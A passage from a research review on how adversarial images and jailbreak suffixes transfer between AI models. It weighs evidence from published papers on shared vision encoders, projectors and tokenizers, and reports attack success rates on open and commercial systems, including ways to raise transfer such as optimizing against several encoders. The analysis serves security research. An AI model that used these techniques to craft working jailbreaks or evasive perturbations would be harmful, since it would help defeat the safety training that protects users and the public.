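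The researchers used 14 training methods to pretrain encoders with the same small architecture (ResNet18) on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. On each encoder they built classifiers for four image collections, including one of traffic signs. The attacker had the encoder and some images, but not the classifiers. With a budget of 10/255, the universal perturbation succeeded on average about 79 percent of the time for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 74 percent for those pretrained on ImageNet. Individual results ranged from 30 to 97 percent. A visible patch covering 3 percent of the image succeeded around 90 percent of the time.

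These rates need some care because Zhou and colleagues count any change in the classifier's prediction as a success, so even a change from one wrong answer to another would count. In a quarter of the settings, the attacker's images also came from the same collection the classifier was built for.

Still, the test was demanding in one respect, because a single fixed pattern had to work on images and tasks that the attacker had not seen. Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack remained effective after they fine-tuned an entire encoder for its new task. Attacks may therefore not require frozen layers, at least when any error will satisfy the attacker and the encoder has changed little from its public version. But in the older experiments with student classifiers, images designed to produce a specific wrong answer almost never worked on the student with no frozen layers.

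Zhou and colleagues found that their perturbations also transferred between encoders that had the same architecture but different weights, training methods and pretraining data. This makes it harder to attribute all of the transfer between systems with the same encoder to their shared weights.

### What happens when the encoders differ

An experiment can show that sharing an encoder matters only if it also tests targets with other encoders. Mei and colleagues included three such targets. They altered images to attack one version of CLIP and tested them on every target, with twice the budget for targets that didn't contain that version.

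| Target | Vision encoder | Budget | CIDEr, unaltered | CIDEr, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 |
| OpenFlamingo 9B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 79.7 | 3.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | from BLIP-2 | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | its own | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 |
| Qwen-VL | a larger CLIP (bigG) | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 |

The two models that contained the attacked encoder lost over 95 percent of their scores. mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL lost only 5 to 6 percent despite the larger perturbation, even though Qwen-VL's encoder is also a kind of CLIP. MiniGPT-4 lost 43 percent.

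mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL might just be sturdier models. Another of Mei and colleagues' experiments rules this out. When they attacked mPLUG-Owl2's own encoder at the same budget of 16/255, its score fell to 9.1, and the same treatment brought Qwen-VL down to 19.3. Those images in turn did almost nothing elsewhere. LLaVA scored 114.5 on the images made against mPLUG-Owl2 and 119.4 on those made against Qwen-VL, about the same as on unaltered photographs. So each of these models was vulnerable to images made against its own encoder and nearly immune to images made against somebody else's. This is the best evidence that the encoder is what carries the attack.

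Zhang and colleagues found a smaller decline on newer models. They made their images against CLIP ViT-L/14, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. VT-Attack, a 2024 method that also works through the encoder, succeeded on 46.0 percent of images with LLaVA, 31.4 percent with Qwen2.5-VL, 31.6 percent with InternVL3 and 28.2 percent with Kimi-VL, which has yet another encoder. Zhang and colleagues' own method succeeded on 55.4, 39.0 and 41.2 percent with the first three models.

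Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a separate AI model, given the unaltered picture and the model's new caption, judged that the caption could not reasonably describe the picture. A vague or incomplete caption could still be judged acceptable. Four different judge models agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time on a sample of 100 images, so the choice of judge probably doesn't matter much. A caption can lose most of its CIDEr score through unusual wording and still be acceptable to such a judge, so 46 percent success can't be compared directly with a 94 percent loss of CIDEr.

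### A puzzle about LLaVA

Even by Zhang and colleagues' own measure, sharing an encoder didn't have a consistent effect. They list CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder of both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, yet VT-Attack succeeded on 46.0 percent of images with LLaVA and 99.8 percent with OpenFlamingo.

The result for LLaVA is also low compared with Mei and colleagues' test of the same method, in which VT-Attack reduced LLaVA's CIDEr from 115.5 to 12.2 at half the budget. With a score that low, it seems very unlikely that more than half of the captions still fitted their pictures. But Mei and colleagues ran the method for ten times as many steps, which may account for part of the difference.

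Another possibility is that the encoders didn't match exactly. OpenAI released two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 with different weights, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for 336, and the standard release of LLaVA-1.5 uses the second. Zhang and colleagues name only "CLIP ViT-L/14". If they made their images against the 224-pixel version, then LLaVA's encoder had been trained a little further than the source, and only OpenFlamingo's was an identical copy. That would fit the two success rates rather well, and it would mean that even a small amount of further training can make the attack much less successful.

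OpenFlamingo also makes many errors without any attack. On unaltered pictures, Zhang and colleagues reported a "success rate" of 54.0 percent for OpenFlamingo and 7.2 percent for LLaVA in image classification, and 90.0 and 51.2 percent on questions about text in images. VT-Attack raised the rates on questions to 98.2 and 61.6 percent, so most of the apparent success there would have occurred anyway. They don't give a corresponding rate for captions, but the judge would presumably reject some ordinary captions too. The weakest attack they tried scored between 13 and 21 percent on every newer model, and those rates may be largely background error.

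### How much is sharing and how much is a strong attack?

The most useful comparison keeps the target fixed. Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA with images made against four different encoders.

| Encoder used to make the images | VT-Attack | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B (trained without text) | 19.2% | 19.6% |

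With either method, switching from the matching encoder to another one reduced the attack's effectiveness by 18 to 36 percentage points. VT-Attack with the smaller CLIP might be an exception. Its true figure is uncertain because the paper gives exactly the same values for a different method, which looks like a copying error. The comparison is also limited because the four encoders differ in size and training, as well as in how closely they match LLaVA's. Perhaps the smaller CLIP is just a worse source for any target. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, however, each encoder worked against its own system, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

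The choice of method made a similar difference. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the source and LLaVA as the target, success rates ranged from 17.6 percent for the weakest method to 55.4 percent for the strongest. The strongest method still reached 36.6 percent with a CLIP model that LLaVA doesn't use, which beat three weaker methods using the matching one. So you can't tell from the success rate alone whether a target contains the attacker's encoder.

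Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer partly to differences in which regions of an image matter to each model. Besides the low overlap between encoders mentioned earlier, they compared full rankings of image patches by importance, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.157 between SigLIP and the large CLIP and −0.067 between SigLIP and the smaller CLIP.

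Overlap in important regions can't explain the advantage of a matching encoder, because the regions important to LLaVA don't match those important to its own type of encoder either. LLaVA's rank correlation with the large CLIP was 0.032, and its overlap in the most important patches was almost the same with the smaller CLIP as with the large one. Yet images made against the large CLIP worked far better on LLaVA. The simpler explanation is that a matching encoder guarantees a large Δ, wherever in the image the encoder's attention is.

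Knowing which regions of an image matter seems to help the attacker in general. Zhang and colleagues used a description of the picture to find the parts it refers to, such as the dog in a photograph of a dog on grass. Their rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.325 with LLaVA's own. Concentrating the changes on the parts described raised attack success by 6 to 8 points on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The last two have different encoders, so this part of the gain doesn't depend on a shared encoder.

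### Commercial models and several encoders at once

Transfer depends heavily on the attack, as results on closed products show most clearly. With images made against a single CLIP encoder, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded on 16.6 percent of images with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12.4 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, close to what may be the background rate. Doubling the allowed pixel change to 16/255 raised these rates to at most about 20 percent.

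They then optimized the images against three CLIP encoders of different sizes at once, varying them randomly during the process so that the result wouldn't depend on one exact size or position. At the original budget of 8/255, the success rate rose to 80.0 percent on GPT-4o, 66.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7 percent on GPT-5.4. VT-Attack with the same additions reached 64.3, 58.5 and 63.7 percent.

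OpenAI and Google have not published details of these models' vision components, so we can't completely rule out some common ancestry with CLIP. But if GPT-4o had contained the CLIP encoder used in the first test, we would expect far more than 16.6 percent. An attacker does not seem to need an identical encoder. A perturbation that works on three encoders probably depends less on the quirks of any one and more on features that many vision models use, so it is more likely to work on a fourth.

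Altered images can also carry over better when they are made against a hardened encoder. When Mei and colleagues made images against a hardened CLIP instead of the original, mPLUG-Owl2's caption score fell from 132.3 to 88.0, Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 101.4, and MiniGPT-4's from 96.7 to 8.9. Images made against the original CLIP had barely affected the first two models. They suggest that because a hardened encoder is not affected by superficial changes, an attack on it has to alter what almost any encoder would extract from the picture.

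Shayegani and colleagues were therefore right that a public encoder gives an attacker a way into closed products, even those that don't contain that encoder. Sharing an encoder makes the attack easier and more reliable. When the encoder is the same, a perturbation of 2/255 made against one network is enough to ruin nearly every caption. When it differs, the attacker needs a larger perturbation, several source encoders or a hardened one, and still fails on a fair share of images. A developer who switches to a private encoder can expect protection against the easiest attacks, but not much more.

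Zhang and colleagues also altered 100 chest X-rays, asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses for each, and report that the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time. In one case, the model changed its diagnosis from "lung opacity" to COVID-19, with high confidence and invented findings. Without the model's error rate on unaltered X-rays, we can't tell how much of the 61 percent is due to the attack. General-purpose models may well make many mistakes on this task, and Zhang and colleagues note that lung opacity and COVID-19 are hard to tell apart.

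### From altered files to deployed systems

Images are often processed before they reach a model, which can weaken an attack. JPEG compression reduced the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' single-encoder attack from 55.4 to 34.2 percent on LLaVA and from 16.6 to 8.4 percent on GPT-4o. On OpenFlamingo, the attack still succeeded 74.4 percent of the time, down from 99.6 percent. A slower defence, which adds noise to the picture and regenerates it with an image generator, reduced the average success rate across eight models from about 43 to 26 percent. An attacker who expected compression could try to make images that survive it, so these reductions may not last.

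The reasoning about Δ also applies to other inputs. EmbeddingGemma 2 and the smaller Gemma 4 models contain the same frozen audio encoder, so an altered recording must shift that encoder's output identically in all of them. The same is true of an altered image given to two robot-control models that share a frozen vision encoder. However, the experiments above only involve still images, and Zhang and colleagues leave audio-language models and robots to future work. A robot's camera also sees a scene from changing angles and in changing light, so a perturbation that works in an image file might fail there. Because a robot's error could do more harm than a bad caption, it's worth testing these systems directly instead of extrapolating from LLaVA.

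## Why do jailbreak images mostly fail to carry over, even with a shared encoder?

A jailbreak image gets a VLM to answer the harmful request sent with it. Such images are easy to make against an open model, but researchers who tried to make them carry over to other models mostly failed. If they carried over as well as the images that cause misreadings, one made on a public model would work on every product with the same encoder.

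### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2025). They studied over 40 open VLMs, mostly from Prismatic, a family designed for controlled comparisons. They built 18 of these by combining each of six language models with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP plus DINOv2). Training changes only the language model and the projector that connects it to the vision encoder, so any two Prismatic models with the same encoder share an identical component.

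The researchers wanted one image that would work with any harmful request, so they tested each image on requests they had not used to make it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus judged whether the answers were both harmful and useful to someone who wanted to do harm, so gibberish didn't count.

The first experiment used images optimized against one model at a time, for 30 of the models. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not that model's language model had been safety-trained. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model as the source.

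Attacking several models at once often improves transfer, as it did for the images that GPT-4o misread. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore designed each image to jailbreak eight VLMs at once, using three different sets of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set and none outside it. Surprisingly, jailbreaking eight models together took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

One suggested explanation is that images give the attacker too much freedom. A text suffix of 20 tokens has roughly 10^100 possible values, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. With so many options, the optimization can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of eight models but fails on a ninth. This can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who only wants a wrong caption also has an enormous number of images to choose from, and those attacks do carry over between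 systems with the same encoder.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They do explain why Niu and colleagues' earlier claim of success was weak. Niu's group counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models answered harmful requests without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25 percent, roughly what Schaeffer's group saw across its own models with no attack. When Schaeffer's group gave LLaVA the request from one of Niu's published examples without any image, LLaVA produced almost the same harmful answer.

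### Transfer between near-copies

To find out where transfer begins, Schaeffer and colleagues used models that were almost the same. All of them combined CLIP ViT-L/14 with the language model Vicuna 7B, and their connectors started from the same random weights. They created a jailbreak image to attack one model, then tested it on the others.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Harmful and useful answers |
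|---|---|
| Not at all (the attacked model itself) | about 87.5% |
| Additional training data | 40 to 60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | about 40%, against about 30% without the attack |
| Connector trained alone first | no transfer |

Ordinary further training alone gradually weakened the attack, and the third row shows the end of that decline. The image worked best on versions with a quarter or half a pass of extra training, less well after two passes, and hardly at all after three.

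In the last row, the attacked model's connector and language model learned together in a single stage. The target's connector learned alone, with the language model frozen, before the two learned together. The two recipes produce equally capable models, and here both models started from identical weights. The extra stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point for the joint training. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer.

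Images made against two near-copies at once transferred better than images made against one, and images made against eight came close to the maximum possible success on the ninth. The exception was the two-stage model, which resisted even images made against the other eight. An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a closed product, but a developer who publishes many checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of an open VLM supplies them.

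These nine models all contain the same vision encoder, yet transfer among them ranged from nearly complete to none. A shared encoder therefore isn't enough for a jailbreak image to carry over, and what happens after the encoder matters a great deal.

### After the projector

Gupta and colleagues looked for where VLMs stop representing images alike. They gave 100 small photographs to a range of VLMs and compared the models' internal vectors at the outputs of the vision encoder and the projector, and at the last layer of the language model. After the projector, no two VLMs had vectors pointing in similar directions for the same photographs. By the last layer, the vectors were highly similar again among VLMs built on the same language model.

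Some groups of models were already highly similar just after the projector when measured by CKA, which ignores rotation. These models therefore seem to arrange the photographs in much the same way but in different coordinates, like the two networks that differ by a matrix Q.

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues bypassed the encoder and projector by taking the vectors that the projector had produced for an image and optimizing them directly against the language model. The resulting vectors did jailbreak other VLMs. They concluded that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring, and that the language models behind it are similar enough to share the weakness. An attacker can't use this method on a chatbot, because nobody can upload such vectors to one.

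Because this experiment bypassed two parts at once, it can't separate the projector's role from the encoder's. In the comparison of one-stage and two-stage training, both models had the same encoder, so the difference between them must have arisen after it. Together, the two results are good evidence that the projector is responsible for the failed transfer.

The language models are probably also similar only to a limited extent. Soft prompts enter a language model at the same point as vectors optimized after the projector, and they mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. Such vectors may therefore transfer mainly between VLMs whose language models are related.

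The language models were not simply immune to transferred attacks, since text jailbreaks did carry over between many of the Prismatic VLMs.

### How fragile the images are

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) made jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5 and then slightly changed the model's weights. A change of just 0.0002 could stop an image from working. Their explanation, which doesn't single out the projector, is that jailbreak images seem to depend on very exact conditions inside the source model that another VLM is unlikely to reproduce.

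They also mixed a jailbreak image's internal vectors with those of an ordinary photograph. At the 31st layer, close to the output, the attack still worked when 40 percent of the mixture came from the photograph. At the 11th layer, it worked only when less than 10 percent came from the photograph. So the attack is more fragile in the earlier layers, closer to the projector. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that VLMs with the same language model agree much less just after the projector than at the end.

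Lin and colleagues also found that the longer they optimized an image, the more it relied on fine detail with little meaning. An attacker who keeps improving an image on the source model may therefore be making it more specific to that model.

### Why misreadings carry over when jailbreaks don't

The earlier example with two projectors offers an explanation. Many different shifts in the language model's input will spoil a caption, but probably only a few directions push the model towards compliance, and a second projector can easily turn the shift away from those. The attacker also wants the image to work with every harmful request, so the shift has to be even more precise.

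This account is an inference from separate experiments. The misreading studies and the jailbreak studies used different models, perturbation limits and scoring. A direct test would make both misreading images and jailbreak images on one VLM, then try them all on a second VLM with the same frozen encoder.

Gupta and colleagues list other differences between their group's jailbreak images and those that have transferred. Some of the transferred images changed what the picture visibly showed. Others only provoked toxic language in general or targeted one particular output, rather than compliance with any request. The researchers say it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

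Every projector has to learn to pass on what is in a picture, so a jailbreak that works because the model recognizes something in the image could survive a change of projector, and perhaps even a change of encoder. This reason for transfer doesn't apply to a jailbreak that depends on an arbitrary displacement of the image's embedding.

### Claims of wider transfer

Two papers from 2026 report jailbreak images that work on models they were not made against. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues used a single open VLM to make an image that raised the rate of harmful answers on five other open models and, by a smaller amount, on three commercial ones. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues found that an image made against one vision encoder also worked on several VLMs with other encoders. They call this a "monoculture-style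 vulnerability" of shared visual representations.

On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the five open models in Cui and colleagues' test gave harmful answers 52 percent of the time with the attack and 6 percent without it. On SafeBench, another set, the rates were 71 and 41 percent. However, the researchers had also reworded the requests. For four of the five models they measured the effects separately, here on AdvBench:

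| Condition | Harmful answers, average of four unseen models |
|---|---|
| No attack | about 6% |
| Reworded requests, no jailbreak image | about 26% |
| Reworded requests, image made without special constraints | about 30% |
| Reworded requests, image from the full method | about 58% |

The rewording accounts for a good part of the rise, but its share varies widely between models. The rewording alone brought LLaVA-1.6 to 91 percent, and the image added less than 2 points. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the rewording alone gave 10 percent and the image raised this to 72, so the image clearly does carry over to some models.

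The third row of the table nearly repeats the older negative result. Images made without the constraints produced harmful answers to 63 percent of the requests on the source model, but raised that rate by only about 4 points on the others. Cui and colleagues therefore show that the older result depended on the type of optimization, as Schaeffer's group had said it might. This is consistent with what Schaeffer's group found for the kind of image it made, but the broader suggestion that VLMs are robust to transferred image jailbreaks in general no longer holds.

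Cui's group noticed letter-like patterns in the images that carried over. They argue that many VLMs recognize such patterns because they have all learned to read text in pictures. If so, these images get past the projector because they contain recognizable content.

Yang and colleagues combined their image with two text-based attacks, but also tested it alone on six open VLMs. On average, the image alone raised the share of harmful answers from 17.5 to 59.6 percent. That average includes MiniGPT-4, whose encoder they had used to make the image. Without MiniGPT-4, the share still rose from 14.5 to 53.5 percent. The effect varied widely between models. mPLUG-Owl2 reached 85 percent, while Llama 3.2 Vision reached only 17.5 percent, up from 10 percent with no attack.

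This is weak evidence for monoculture in the sense of many systems depending on one component. The image worked better on mPLUG-Owl2, which has its own vision encoder, than on LLaVA-1.5. Yang and colleagues may well be right that the models learned similar representations from similar data, but they didn't measure this. Neither 2026 paper compared targets that share the source's encoder with targets that don't. So the finding that a matching encoder doesn't help jailbreak images transfer still stands, at least for the images that Schaeffer's group made.

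Some other reports of transfer are hard to interpret because they don't give the rate of harmful answers without an attack. Lin and colleagues made 100 standard jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5 and tried them all on LLaVA-1.6. For 35 percent of AdvBench requests, at least one image led to a harmful answer. Cui and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 gave harmful answers to 21 percent of these requests with no attack. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but trying 100 images on each request seems to have helped the attacker rather little.

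The evidence on commercial models is mixed. Cui and colleagues report an average rise from 20 to 32 percent on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests and didn't separate the effect of the image from that of the rewording. Even with an improved method, Lin and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to at most 3 percent of requests when they allowed a single attempt. Developers have since released several newer generations of these models, which none of these studies cover.

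### Models trained on images and text from the start

Gupta and colleagues only examined VLMs that join a separate vision encoder to a language model. Some models instead learn from images and text together from the start. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Chameleon family, then the only open models of this kind. Chameleon turns each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them in the same sequence as text tokens. It has no projector trained afterwards to connect two finished models.

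The best jailbreak images optimized on Chameleon-7B made it give harmful answers to 72.5 percent of requests that weren't used in the optimization. They got no harmful answers from the larger Chameleon-30B. On a version of LLaVA-1.6, the rate of harmful answers was 8.8 percent with no attack and 10.0 percent with the images. The best text suffix optimized on Chameleon-7B raised LLaVA's rate to 41.3 percent.

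Chameleon-30B was hard to attack. It refused 98.8 percent of the requests with no attack applied, and even the best text suffix succeeded on only 6.3 percent. Rando and colleagues note that the Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

Some of the images are also weaker evidence about transfer. Chameleon's conversion of pictures into tokens blocks the usual kind of optimization, so the researchers replaced it with one of two approximations, and they measured the 72.5 percent success rate with the approximation in place. In a related test, images made with one version fell from 70 percent success to zero when Chameleon-7B processed them normally, so we could hardly expect them to work on a different model. Images made with the other version fell from 71.3 to 47.5 percent. These are better evidence that transfer fails, because they still worked on their source model but never on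 Chameleon-30B.

The two Chameleon models have no projector, so a projector can't be what stops jailbreak images from transferring between them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may still represent images differently, but they haven't tested this. Two sizes of one model family are also too few to show how models without projectors behave in general.

Lin and colleagues report single-attempt success rates of 1 to 4 percent on two models they class as "early-fusion", the term for this design. But one of the two, Qwen2.5-VL, has a separate vision encoder, so their results don't supply the missing evidence on this design. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the largest commercial models now learn from images and text together. We therefore have the least evidence about the systems most people use. Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate vision encoder, would be a good open model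 to test.

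## What do shared tokenizers and vocabularies carry between language models?

Jailbreak images mostly failed to carry over between VLMs, but text jailbreaks often succeeded. All text enters a language model through its tokenizer, and developers often reuse another model's tokenizer. For instance, Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's, and MPT-7B-8k uses the one from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, according to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025). If a shared vision encoder helps altered images carry over, a shared tokenizer might do the same for text.

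### How a tokenizer differs from an encoder

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list, called its vocabulary, and outputs only each piece's number in that list. Each language model looks up its own vector for each number, so two models with the same tokenizer receive the same numbers for any text but represent them with different vectors.

A tokenizer determines which token sequences can reach a model. Unlike a vision encoder, it has no gradients or representation of meaning, so an attacker cannot optimize against it or use it to tell which strings will make the model misbehave.

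An optimized token sequence can be lost when it is sent as text, even if the target model uses the same tokenizer. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes. If an attacker optimizes a sequence on a model with this tokenizer and gets the tokens "13" and "37", a chatbot that accepts only text has to be sent "1337", which the tokenizer splits into "133" and "7". Some other tokenizers would split it into four single digits. In general, if D_A joins model A's tokens into text and E_B splits text into tokens for model B, then B receives E_B(D_A(t)) instead of the optimized sequence t.

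In practice, most of a jailbreak suffix's tokens stay the same when another model's tokenizer splits it. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, compared six tokenizers, including those of Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and GPT-4. On average, 49 percent of one vocabulary's entries also existed in another. But when a second tokenizer split the same suffix, about 81 percent of the tokens were the same for suffixes made on one model, and 84 percent for suffixes made on several. This is presumably because suffixes contain many common words and fragments, which most vocabularies include.

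### The dispute over text suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) reported that suffixes optimized on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also jailbroke commercial models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy questioned how general this was in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They made new suffixes on the same combinations of models and tested them on 13 open models. They used an AI judge to measure how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, whereas Zou's group had searched the answers for set phrases.

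Some of the suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. Developers had trained these three for safety using preferences between answers, but Guanaco and MPT had no such training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Some of these failures reflect a weak attack. The suffixes that Meade's group made directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average, so there was little reason to expect them to work on other models. With a newer method, Nurlanov and colleagues succeeded on 90.2 percent of requests with Llama2-7B-Chat, compared with 43.9 percent for the method that Zou's group had used. Suffixes made on this model alone also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 68.3 percent of requests. However, Nurlanov's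 group optimized suffixes separately for each request and tried up to 20 of them, whereas Meade's group wanted one suffix that worked for many requests.

So suffixes can transfer to commercial models, as Zou's group reported, but Meade's group was right that no one can count on a given suffix to do so. The commercial targets in the newer study were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are all several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

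Suffixes designed for other purposes can also transfer between models. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes 10-token suffixes that make a model reason for longer than it needs to, which costs its operator money. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama-based reasoning model went from 574 tokens of reasoning to 1,914, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers report that the suffixes also lengthened the reasoning of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

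### Sixteen models with shared parts

Gupta and colleagues tested suffixes on 16 Prismatic VLMs, built on language models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They optimized each suffix on two VLMs from one family and tried it on the other 14. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, even for a single suffix.

There was some sign of stronger transfer between VLMs whose language models came from the same family. Sharing a vision encoder seemed to make little or no difference. This isn't surprising, because the researchers gave the models no images, so the encoder could have mattered only through its effect on the language model during the VLM's training.

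Models in a family tend to share much more than a tokenizer. Their developers probably trained them on similar data, and VLMs built on the same language model also started from the same weights. This experiment can't show how much each of these contributes to the family effect.

### How much does the tokenizer explain?

Nurlanov and colleagues' results allow a rough check because some of their models share a tokenizer and others don't. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 and uses the same tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo also share one. The second column of this table gives the proportion of a suffix's tokens under the source model's tokenizer that also appear when the GPT tokenizer splits the suffix.

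| Source model | Tokens in common with GPT | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Success on GPT-4 Turbo | Success on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86% | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna | 86% | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | 100% | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |

Llama 3 splits the suffixes into tokens almost exactly as GPT-3.5 does, but suffixes from Llama 3 worked on GPT-3.5 less often than suffixes from Llama 2. This gap may be partly due to chance. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test set had 41 requests and that the gap is only seven requests. Other differences are too large to explain by chance. Suffixes from Llama 2 worked on Gemini about six times as often as suffixes from Vicuna, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2. Suffixes from every source model worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4,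 although those two models receive identical token sequences.

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that optimizing against several tokenizers at once is the key to transfer, but the benefit may well come from having more varied models, whatever their tokenizers. Their best results came from combinations of models, and models with different tokenizers also differ in their training. Adding Vicuna to the pair of Llama 2 and Qwen introduced no new tokenizer, yet success rose from 78.0 to 82.9 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 46.3 to 51.2 percent on Gemini. When they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 in that group of three, success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2 to 22.0 percent but fell on the other two targets.

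Meade and colleagues' results on open models are consistent with this. Suffixes made on Vicuna failed on Llama2-7B-Chat, which has the same tokenizer, but had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, which has a different one. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

A suffix's effect inside the target model seems to matter more. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. For each model they calculated a refusal direction, the average internal vector for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed a model's internal vector strongly away from this direction were more likely to transfer. Requests less aligned with the direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak.

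Ball and colleagues didn't study the tokenizer, but they found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Nurlanov and colleagues found that, in earlier models from these families, each tokenizer kept 99 to 100 percent of the other's tokens, so differences in how the tokenizers split text can't easily explain why transfer is stronger in one direction. Ball and colleagues note that Llama 3.2 is more thoroughly safety-trained than Qwen 2.5.

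Changing a model's behaviour without changing its tokenizer can also increase transfer, as in Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment.

No published study of suffix transfer appears to have run the opposite experiment, changing the tokenizer and holding everything else fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues released 14 language models with the same architecture, training data and initialization but different tokenizers. These models have had no safety training, so a researcher would have to add some before testing jailbreaks, or choose another target behaviour. The tokenizer's own contribution remains unknown, but existing comparisons show that a matching tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a suffix to transfer.

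A shared tokenizer makes it easier for an attacker to use gradients to optimize one suffix against several models at once. The method of Zou's group uses gradients to choose replacement tokens from one vocabulary, so it is hard to apply to models with different vocabularies together. For this reason, Meade and colleagues couldn't optimize a suffix against Llama 2 together with Gemma or Starling. Newer methods that need no gradients, such as Nurlanov and colleagues', avoid this problem.

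### Weaknesses that come with a vocabulary

Tokenizers have a clearer effect on how well models handle ordinary variations in text. Altıntaş and colleagues asked their 14 models simple questions in five languages, then changed the wording or spelling as people do by accident or habit, such as by making typos or leaving out accents. Average accuracy fell by 17 to 27 percent, depending on the tokenizer. For example, if the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) is missing its space, Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which breaks up both words.

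Larger models had the problem too. Three models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 26 percent at 300 million parameters, 26 percent at 1 billion and 22 percent at 7 billion. A developer who reuses a tokenizer is therefore likely to inherit much of its sensitivity to such changes.

A shared tokenizer can also pass a fix from one model to another. Decorative Unicode letters, which look like ordinary letters in an unusual font, reduced accuracy by 53 percent on average. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones. Any model trained with that tokenizer should get the same benefit, but it won't be able to write the decorative characters.

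Some vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens, which rarely or never occurred in the model's training data. The best-known example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues explain that the vectors for such tokens probably still have their random values from before training. A model that encounters one may respond erratically. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo detected these tokens automatically by combining checks of the tokenizer, the model's weights and its responses, and found them in a wide range of models.

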